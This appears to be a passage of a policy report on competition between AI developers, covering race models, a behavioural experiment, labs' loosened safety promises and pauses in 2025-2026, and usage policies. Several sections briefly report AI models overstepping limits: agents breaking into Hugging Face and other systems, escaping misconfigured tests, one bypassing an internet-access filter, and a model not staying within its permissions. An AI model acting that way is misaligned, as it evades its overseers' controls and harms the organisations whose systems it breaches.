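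Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams were always safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capability. Such teams cannot tell that a race is close, so they don't react to it. When everybody's capability is public, the leading team's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge if both μ and enmity are low.

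The model includes no bystanders, and a disaster would leave the teams themselves with nothing, yet they still take large risks. Competition can therefore cause carelessness without the externality described earlier. The model has large gaps, though. It assumes that each team chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do, and that being more careful always slows a team down. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face came from models still being tested.

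Later work mostly supports the view that more competitors mean more danger. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range of human abilities. They find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to the disaster its rivals may cause and gives up any chance of winning the race.

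In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of competition from that of the externality. In his main example, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human scientists. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. On average, competition accounts for 65% of that difference and the externality for the rest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, competition accounts for 44%.

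The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario, not from measurements, and Gan set the strength of competition at whatever level would make labs race that fast. His model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but not whether it is that strong.

### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues' result on information is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open. But the result depends on each team choosing only once, so a team can use what it knows to judge how close the race is but can't respond to a rival's restraint with restraint of its own.

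*Racing to Ruin* models firms that each advance until they decide to stop for good. At some point, the risk from going further outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If both firms can see each other perfectly, neither goes beyond that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. When news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops may lose ground for a long time before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

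Trust between firms also affects whether they stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a "crazy type" that will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race to disaster. At moderate levels of trust, better information can do harm, though for a different reason than in the 2013 model. A firm that will quickly learn if its rival stops can wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops.

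The same economists' *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which firms can pause and restart while safety research advances steadily. At low risk, racing is the only stable pattern among strategies that depend only on the current state of the race. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, and the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, and which one occurs depends on firms' expectations, much as in the stag hunt. Waiting is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that stops waiting can then build a bigger lead before others respond.

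How fast a developer moves therefore depends partly on what it learns about its rivals. It has a reason to hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but it may be able to slow down safely if it learns promptly that the rival has slowed down. Unfortunately, an inspection that shows a rival has slowed down may also show that it is close behind.

Gan considers a more radical openness, in which every lab publishes its findings on capabilities immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. He accepts that real publication falls well short of this, because labs publish late, withhold some research, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading the rest.

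### An experiment with paid players

All these models assume that developers calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. It recruited 471 people between June 2024 and July 2025 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 340 finished the experiment and 338 were included in the main analysis. Half of those 338 were women, 44% were South African, and their average age was 28.5. Participants received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

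Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other player. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

If both players chose Safe in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player earned 0.6. The player further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and if they tied, each got 50.

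Playing Unsafe carried the risk of a "setback" that wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time therefore had a 30% risk. Only winners and players who tied could have a setback, so losers kept their points from each round.

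The prize was so large that a lead of half a step was decisive. In a nine-round game in the 60% group, a player facing a rival who always chose Safe could play Unsafe once, at a 6.7% risk of a setback, to win 100 points instead of 50. But if both players always chose Unsafe, they could expect 27 points each in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. In the 10% group, always choosing Unsafe was slightly better, at 61 points each.

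From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in each of the other two groups. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's prediction that players would be more careful with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%. The data also did not support their prediction that players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played.

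The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan in advance. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each extra step of lead. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the published coefficients together imply the opposite pattern, with slightly more Unsafe choices when ahead. These results therefore do not support a claim as strong as "falling behind drives unsafe development."

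The rival's last move was a better predictor. After a player chose Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. But in the type of analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, the association was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, re-analysed the data and got nearly the same coefficients. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the paper's authors, and it uses the same players, so it checks the arithmetic but cannot show that other people would behave the same way. It also reports that winners played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers, which is unsurprising because Unsafe moves players faster.

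We can infer little about AI companies from this experiment. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. Unsafe also earned more points in each round, regardless of the race, so some players may have chosen it for the points. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real accident can also hurt rivals and bystanders. The players also had no boards, regulators or customers, and no way to talk to each other. The experiment does offer modest support for one idea in the models, that people tend to respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves.

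### When safety pays

Companies can sometimes make money by being careful, which none of the players could do. In the first game, a reward of more than 1 for being careful would be as effective as the fine.

Customers can reward developers for spending on safety. A bank that offers its clients a chatbot may pay more for a model that won't reveal their account details, but it has much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. Safety that customers can't observe is also hard to sell, since they can compare prices and speed more easily than the quality of a developer's internal testing.

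Careful developers may find it easier to recruit, because few people know how to build frontier models and some of them would rather work for a company they trust. Liability makes going fast less profitable, within the limits already described. A serious accident can also ruin a developer's reputation, although its competitors may suffer some of the damage if the public comes to distrust AI in general.

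Speed brings developers many of the same rewards as safety. Askell and colleagues list the advantages of finishing first, including a better reputation, access to talent, data and hardware, and customers who would find it costly to switch. A developer that spends an extra six months on safety may gain some customers but lose others to a product already on sale.

Anthropic's leaders have argued that a careful developer can start a "race to the top" by building leading models while taking precautions. The developer shows that precautions are affordable, customers and recruits begin to expect them, and rivals copy them so as not to look worse. This argument is most plausible in the second game, where a developer mainly needs to be convinced that others will be careful. It is less plausible in the first game, where rivals can take advantage of the careful developer.

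To influence the others, however, the careful developer has to keep up with them, because nobody will copy a company whose models are two years behind. Critics reply that joining a race to improve it also speeds it up, because the newcomer brings more money and researchers and gives the others another rival. Formal models of the race give this reply some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' example with no information, μ at 2 and enmity at 1, adding a third team raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. In Gan's main analysis, each additional lab makes the others race harder, and when one lab holds back, its rivals slow down by less than it does.

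But the teams in those examples are all alike, so the examples cannot show what adding an unusually careful team would do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public developer can sometimes improve matters. A careful company may reduce the danger if it takes the lead from a reckless one, but it probably increases the danger if it only adds another competitor. Much depends on how the race would have gone without the newcomer, which nobody can observe, and every newcomer can believe that it is the careful one.

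### Rivalry between states

Governments can make the same argument about themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that in a race with China to build AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". On that view, an American slowdown is dangerous because it might let a worse government win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race between two states, calls a version of this the "Saviour's Trap". A state that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's sees an extra reward in building it first, so both states hurry if both believe this.

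In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the United States and China have high enmity, since each may regard the other's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster. The bigger difference from a race between companies is that no court or legislature can penalize both countries for going fast. If the players in the first game are two American companies, Congress can fine whichever goes fast.

States can still punish each other, for example through trade restrictions. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to keep the peace by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres. As in the repeated game, the players enforce the agreement themselves, and the threat works only if each side can see what the other is doing. A mistaken accusation could start a conflict.

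If states are in the second game, the lack of an enforcer matters less. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing isn't in any state's interest, because cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, offers most of the benefits at much lower risk. Arms control gives some reason for hope. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a class of nuclear missiles and let each other's inspectors check. But no one could make either side stay in the treaty, and the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. AI would also be harder to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a dangerous model or serving customers.

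Rivalry between states also makes the companies' problem worse. A government could stop its developers from racing by fining the careless ones, but it has a reason not to if it fears falling behind another country.

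## What have developers done with their safeguards under competition?

Because few laws constrained them, developers decided for themselves in 2025 and 2026 how careful to be. They loosened several written safety promises but also delayed or restricted some of their strongest models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development and, by Amodei's account, began holding back a new model, Claude Mythos.

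### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, about what it would do if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that in that case "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and it would announce any adjustment publicly.

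Other developers had similar clauses. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it did so, it would also acknowledge the risk and press the US government for regulation.

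The argument for such clauses is that strict safeguards on one model protect people less once an equally dangerous model is available elsewhere. That is reasonable for one company considered alone, but if many developers have such clauses, the least careful company could set the level for all of them. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10, and a careless rival releases a comparable model with safeguards that rate 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and keep its word, provided it judged the added risk to be small. Every other developer with such a clause could do the same.

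### A week's delay and a missing definition

In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then close to release, might help people make biological weapons, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Rivals were hurrying out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

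Amodei later described the decision as painful because of market pressure. A week is not long, but no outsider knew about the warning, so none would have noticed if he had ignored it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, which it reserves for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released the model without keeping this promise.

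Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did specify which capabilities would require ASL-4. But that policy lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had promised in 2023. The episode shows how easily a developer can rewrite a promise, but it gives little evidence of why Anthropic did so, since the company did not blame competition for the change.

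### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic cited competition as the reason for a much bigger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had contained what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a binary trigger. Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

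Version 3.0 of the policy has no such trigger. Anthropic now promises to delay potentially catastrophic models "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (policy quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*), so the promise lapses if a rival catches up.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an opinion piece from June 2026, reports that he also argued one company's pause would not make the world safer while the rest of the industry kept developing AI quickly. His reasoning describes a stag hunt, in which a company benefits from being careful only if the others are careful too.

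The new clause is weakest when the race is closest, which is also when developers are most reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Anthropic decides whether it has a "significant" lead, but it is unclear when any developer would have one, since Amodei says that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise and $380 billion when it removed it. Tech Trenches doesn't claim that one caused the other, and the coincidence proves little, since almost everything about Anthropic changed in those years. Kaplan's explanation is better evidence, because a company that has built its reputation on safety gains nothing by admitting that it changed its mind in response to its rivals' speed.

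Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, doesn't accept competition as an excuse. He told Axios that AI companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, so "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place." He argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law. His argument is hard to test, but it is a fair reply to any developer that opposed binding rules and then cited the lack of them. Anthropic has supported some rules, including a California safety law in 2025.

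### Four months without Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and called it too dangerous to release to the public. It gave access to selected partners, who used the model to find and fix security vulnerabilities, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported in June. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders could see the restriction only from April, so they have to rely on his account of the first two months.

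The limits on access were not perfect. An unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches.

Anthropic kept selling its other models, and investors did not seem to mind the delay. In late May, while Mythos was still restricted, the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than twice its February valuation. Anthropic may still have lost sales and part of its lead because of the delay. But investors value a company partly for what it has built, and announcing that a model is too powerful to sell also draws attention to its abilities.

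In June Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow AI development, but not through one company acting alone. According to GSMinfo's *Anthropic закликає пригальмувати гонку ШІ, але лише за умови глобальної домовленості*, the company believes that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. Anthropic wanted international coordination and a way to check that everybody was complying.

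### The pauses of August and September

In response to the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

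OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and at first it limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Everyone else was to get the model without those abilities. Restricting a model this way costs a developer much less than withholding it, because most customers don't want to carry out cyberattacks.

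Anthropic also paused some work that summer, after its models had escaped from misconfigured security tests. It suspended certain cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments. The pause on those environments lasted several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI set no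 end date and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

On 28 September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

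This decision put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 six days earlier. In late October, the AI blogger Zvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic clearly had the best product on the market and would keep that position at least until OpenAI released its next models. He already expected a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI seems to have skipped a version but continued to compete.

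On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and ten days later his company, Anthropic, released a stronger model, Opus 5.5. To critics, Anthropic seemed to want everyone to slow down except itself. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes that the launch followed the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic answered this charge when it launched the model, saying that its call for a slower pace applied to future models that could fully automate AI research. It expected developers to be able to train such models soon. It considered existing safeguards inadequate for those models but not for Opus 5.5, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. The distinction is coherent, since a model can be safe enough to sell and still be a step towards one that isn't. However, revenue from Opus 5.5 helps pay for its successors, so releasing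 it affects how soon the more dangerous models arrive.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the day of Amodei's essay that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* notes that OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027, so the decision may not show restraint.

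### Google kept releasing

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Zvi wrote nearly a month later that Argon was still in its evaluation period. Less than two weeks before the announcement, Google had disclosed, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, that a Gemini model hacked three companies during a test in May. It is unclear whether the hacking was related to the restriction.

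Google did not slow down much otherwise. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick spoke of "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

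Google's releases gave its customers new models to choose from in the weeks when Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back some of theirs. The releases are not evidence of carelessness, and Google may have tested all four models thoroughly.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model from November to January. The delay is to last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its security and safety by January. The company had also put off the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. The pause on releases is to last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

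Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers who had been making models more capable moved to security, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving too. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledged in the essay's notes that smaller research projects continued and will make up some of the lost time.

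Amodei said the delay hurt Anthropic's competitive position, calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic had a three-month lead, six weeks would be nearly half of it.

A six-week delay is less impressive given how fast Anthropic is now moving. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says that METR, an evaluator, reported in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 2 and the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, Anthropic would still advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as it would have at the old pace (2 × 46/52). But each week of delay would also give up twice as much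 progress as before, which supports Amodei's view that the delay is expensive.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. This gives researchers some time to study the new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

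Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he recommends. He responds that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that even a short wait keeps the company from immediately using a new model to develop its successor. The rule is probably only a small burden, because it covers only the new model. Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model, which was their best until the new one arrived.

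### Are the delays real?

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case for doubting Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. The 14 days are hard to verify too, because Amodei did not mention anyone who would check them or publish a record of which research used the new model.

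Anthropic had also apparently disclosed the delay five weeks before the essay, in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October. It listed among the risks to its business that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites a related warning that Anthropic's precautions might leave it improving its models more slowly than less cautious rivals. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic presented the delay to investors as a danger and then, after selling its shares, to everyone else as leadership on safety.

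Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing models, with Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of two others, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, had suggested in September that some of the industry's alarm might be "PR and marketing" ahead of share sales.

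The prospectus supports Anthropic's claim that it postponed something. Tech Trenches accepts this because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. The two accounts are also compatible, because a safeguard that cost nothing would pose no risk to investors and would deserve little praise.

The cost is also plausible. In the most recent quarter the prospectus covered, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models less than six months old, so delaying a model delays revenue. Prices were also falling, and a company in that market needs new models to keep its prices up. OpenAI had cut one of its prices by a factor of five in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

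The share price is weak evidence either way, because investors had known about the delay since October and funds that track a major stock index had to buy the shares that day. The November releases are a stronger objection, but not a decisive one, because the delay concerned a model that would not have been on sale for months.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's prospectus explained the delay by the need to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Amodei also cites alignment in his essay. Preventing theft protects the public, but it also protects an asset that shareholders paid for. Some of the delay may therefore be caution that a developer would choose for profit alone.

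Zvi finds a deeper conflict in the prospectus. He reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. The 14-day wait is meant to slow this process. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic did not intend to slow down unless the whole industry did. If he is right, Anthropic went further in November than it had told investors it would, though only by six weeks.

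Anthropic could easily settle the question of dates by letting METR's staff, or other outside evaluators, see the original training schedule and confirm when training starts. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a period that includes the day of the filing. Until Anthropic allows this, there is fairly good evidence of a delay, but only Anthropic's word for its length.

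### Has anyone copied the restraint?

Amodei's broader answer to the sceptics is the "race to the top", in which other companies copy Anthropic's precautions. As Amodei (2026) describes the process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

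This mechanism is real, but Amodei names no practice that spread this way, and he is judging his own strategy. Zvi adds that people applying to Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practices it is known for.

The best evidence for Amodei is from September, when he promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic that its employees have. Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Zvi says neither company has since provided all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

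The companies have been slower to copy each other's delays. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a statement calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. They proposed no figure, timetable or enforcement body, and OpenAI had still not committed to a 14-day wait after the essay.

### What set off the restraint, and did it last?

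Nearly every act of restraint followed an accident or a worrying test. OpenAI paused training in August because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and again in September because an agent had evaded a filter. Anthropic's summer pauses also followed break-ins. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns their own staff had raised before release.

Anthropic's November delay is the exception, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. But he announced it after a summer in which Anthropic's models had breached other organisations' systems, and those incidents may have made the delay easier to justify inside the company.

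This pattern fits the idea that competition keeps developers from stopping until something goes wrong. It also fits a more favourable explanation, that developers respond to evidence of danger and had little reason to stop before they had any. The increase in restraint from 2025 to 2026 is also ambiguous, because the models became more dangerous in the same period. A developer could hold back more models than before and still be less careful relative to the risk.

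In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) used public documents to study Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. He concluded that competition can leave a company's ethics staff in place but deprive them of influence, for example by leaving them less time to review a product or no power to stop it. However, all four companies face intense competition, so the study has no comparison group. Public documents are also a poor guide to who wins arguments inside a company.

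The written promises are clearer evidence. Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of its rivals' speed, and OpenAI's clause from 2025 explicitly depends on what rivals do. No developer replaced those promises with an equally firm one, so developers can end their current restraint without breaking a promise.

The delays with a known end were all short: about a week for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two weeks for OpenAI's August pause, and four months for Mythos. A short delay may be enough if the developer uses it to fix the problem. But another OpenAI agent escaped its limits on 20 September, after the August pause had ended, so whatever OpenAI fixed in those two weeks was not enough.

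Anthropic's delay will be a harder test than the others if its work on security and alignment isn't finished by January. It would then have to wait longer while Google sells newer models. It would also have public shareholders to answer to, and its policy lets it go ahead if it decides it has no significant lead.

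## Who decides which uses of an AI system are acceptable?

Few laws specify what customers may do with an AI model, so the developer that sells it usually decides through its own usage policy. Customers, governments and the developer's staff may object to that policy because they disagree about values, about facts, or about who has the authority to decide.

### Values, facts and authority

Suppose a police force wants to use AI to find wanted people in railway station crowds. A critic objects that the state should not know who is travelling where. She and the police disagree about values, and a more accurate system would not reassure her, because it would also be better at tracking innocent travellers.

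Another critic wants the police to catch fugitives but expects the system to pick out the wrong people. He and the police disagree about facts, and a good test could change his mind or theirs.

A city councillor may like a police plan to use an AI system, and trust the system, but insist that the council should decide whether to adopt it, rather than the police or the company selling the software. Proof that the plan would cut crime would not answer her, because her objection is about who has the authority to decide.

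Facts and values are hard to keep apart in practice. Suppose tests show that the system wrongly flags one traveller in 10,000, or ten in a crowd of 100,000. Everyone might accept that figure and still disagree about whether catching one murderer justifies stopping ten innocent people. Calling a system "reliable enough" always involves judging how much error people should tolerate.

People can also give one kind of reason when they mean another. If a developer says it refuses a use because its model is unreliable, but really thinks the use is wrong, a more reliable model will remove the stated reason, but the developer will still object.

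OpenAI's July 2026 principles for national security work combine questions of values, fact and authority. The company's refusal to support mass domestic surveillance is mainly a judgement about values. Its requirement that AI be "reliable enough for the purpose" is partly a matter of fact. The company also describes a question of authority, "who gets to decide how governments use AI", as part of the core question.

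### How developers write and enforce their policies

Developers write their own usage policies and can change them when they like. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) list 14 revisions since February 2021. At first OpenAI reviewed customers' applications before they went live, and it did not allow programs that generated tweets. In late 2022 it stopped requiring customers to register their applications or wait for approval, and said it would monitor for violations instead. The latest version, which took effect on 20 November 2026, requires OpenAI's approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses, and for services that give other people direct access to its models.

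Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn customers it suspects of a violation, limit their use, or suspend or close their accounts. According to the policy, a blocked request does not by itself mean that a customer broke the rules, so Anthropic's filters stop some requests that the policy allows.

Outsiders know little about how well acceptable use policies work. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, examined the policies of 30 developers and found that the developers rarely disclosed how they enforced them. Enforcement often involves closely monitoring customers' conversations, which puts privacy at risk. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor use this way. They may also be unable to sue users who breach their licences, because the licences depend on copyright and lawyers are unsure whether copyright covers a model's weights.

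Klyman also argues that usage policies shift responsibility from developers to users. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires users to cover Meta's costs if their use of the models leads to a claim against the company. A business with lawyers will take such a term seriously, but the term will do much less to deter a suicidal person who asks a chatbot about methods.

### What 30 developers prohibited in 2024

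Klyman's study, which covers policies as they stood in April 2024, is a useful baseline. He went through each policy line by line and found 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content. Beyond that, most named the same few harms:

| Prohibited use | Developers naming it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Privacy violations | 21 |
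| Discrimination | 21 |
| Child abuse or other harm to children | 21 |
| Political content, such as campaigning | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |

More developers named misinformation in their policies than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman takes this to suggest that some cared more about political and reputational risk than about harm. But the figures count only what the policies named. Child sexual abuse material is illegal almost everywhere, so the general ban on illegal content already covered it. Much misinformation is legal, so a developer that wanted to prohibit it had to name it.

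The low figure for weapons matters more because a general ban on illegal content covers a gang making guns but not a licensed arms manufacturer. In 2024, 23 of the 30 developers had no explicit rule against helping licensed arms manufacturers.

The number of restrictions ranged from 69 at Anthropic to six at the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Developers of open-weight models averaged 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for other developers. One explanation Klyman offers for the difference is that developers give up little by prohibiting uses when they cannot enforce the ban.

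These differences complicate enforcement for cloud companies that sell access to several developers' models. Amazon's cloud business sold models from Anthropic and six other developers, including Amazon itself. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the 127 restrictions. To enforce all seven policies, Amazon would have to apply different rules to different models, or the strictest rule to every model.

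Some restrictions mainly protect the developer. Sixteen developers prohibited customers from using their models to build a competing service, and six others banned training a model on the outputs of theirs. In total, 22 developers had a rule against competitors, compared with 21 that named harm to children. OpenAI tightened its own rule in October 2026, explaining that training on another model's outputs can copy that model's abilities without its safeguards. This danger is real, but a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals could benefit from the same rule.

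### Four developers' current policies

The leading developers still disagree about what to prohibit. The dates in this table show when each policy took effect or, for Google, when the company last changed it. The date for Anthropic comes from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. The last column summarises Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Use | OpenAI, 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, 12 November 2026 | Google, 17 December 2024 |
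|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Bans developing, buying or using them, including conventional weapons | Bans designing, making or testing them, including targeting software | Does not name them, but bans facilitating violence and illegal activity |
| Surveillance | Bans live biometric identification in public and unauthorised profiling | Bans tracking people without consent, including by facial recognition, and predictive policing | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
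| Political persuasion | Bans campaigning and lobbying | Bans deceptive campaigning | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes |
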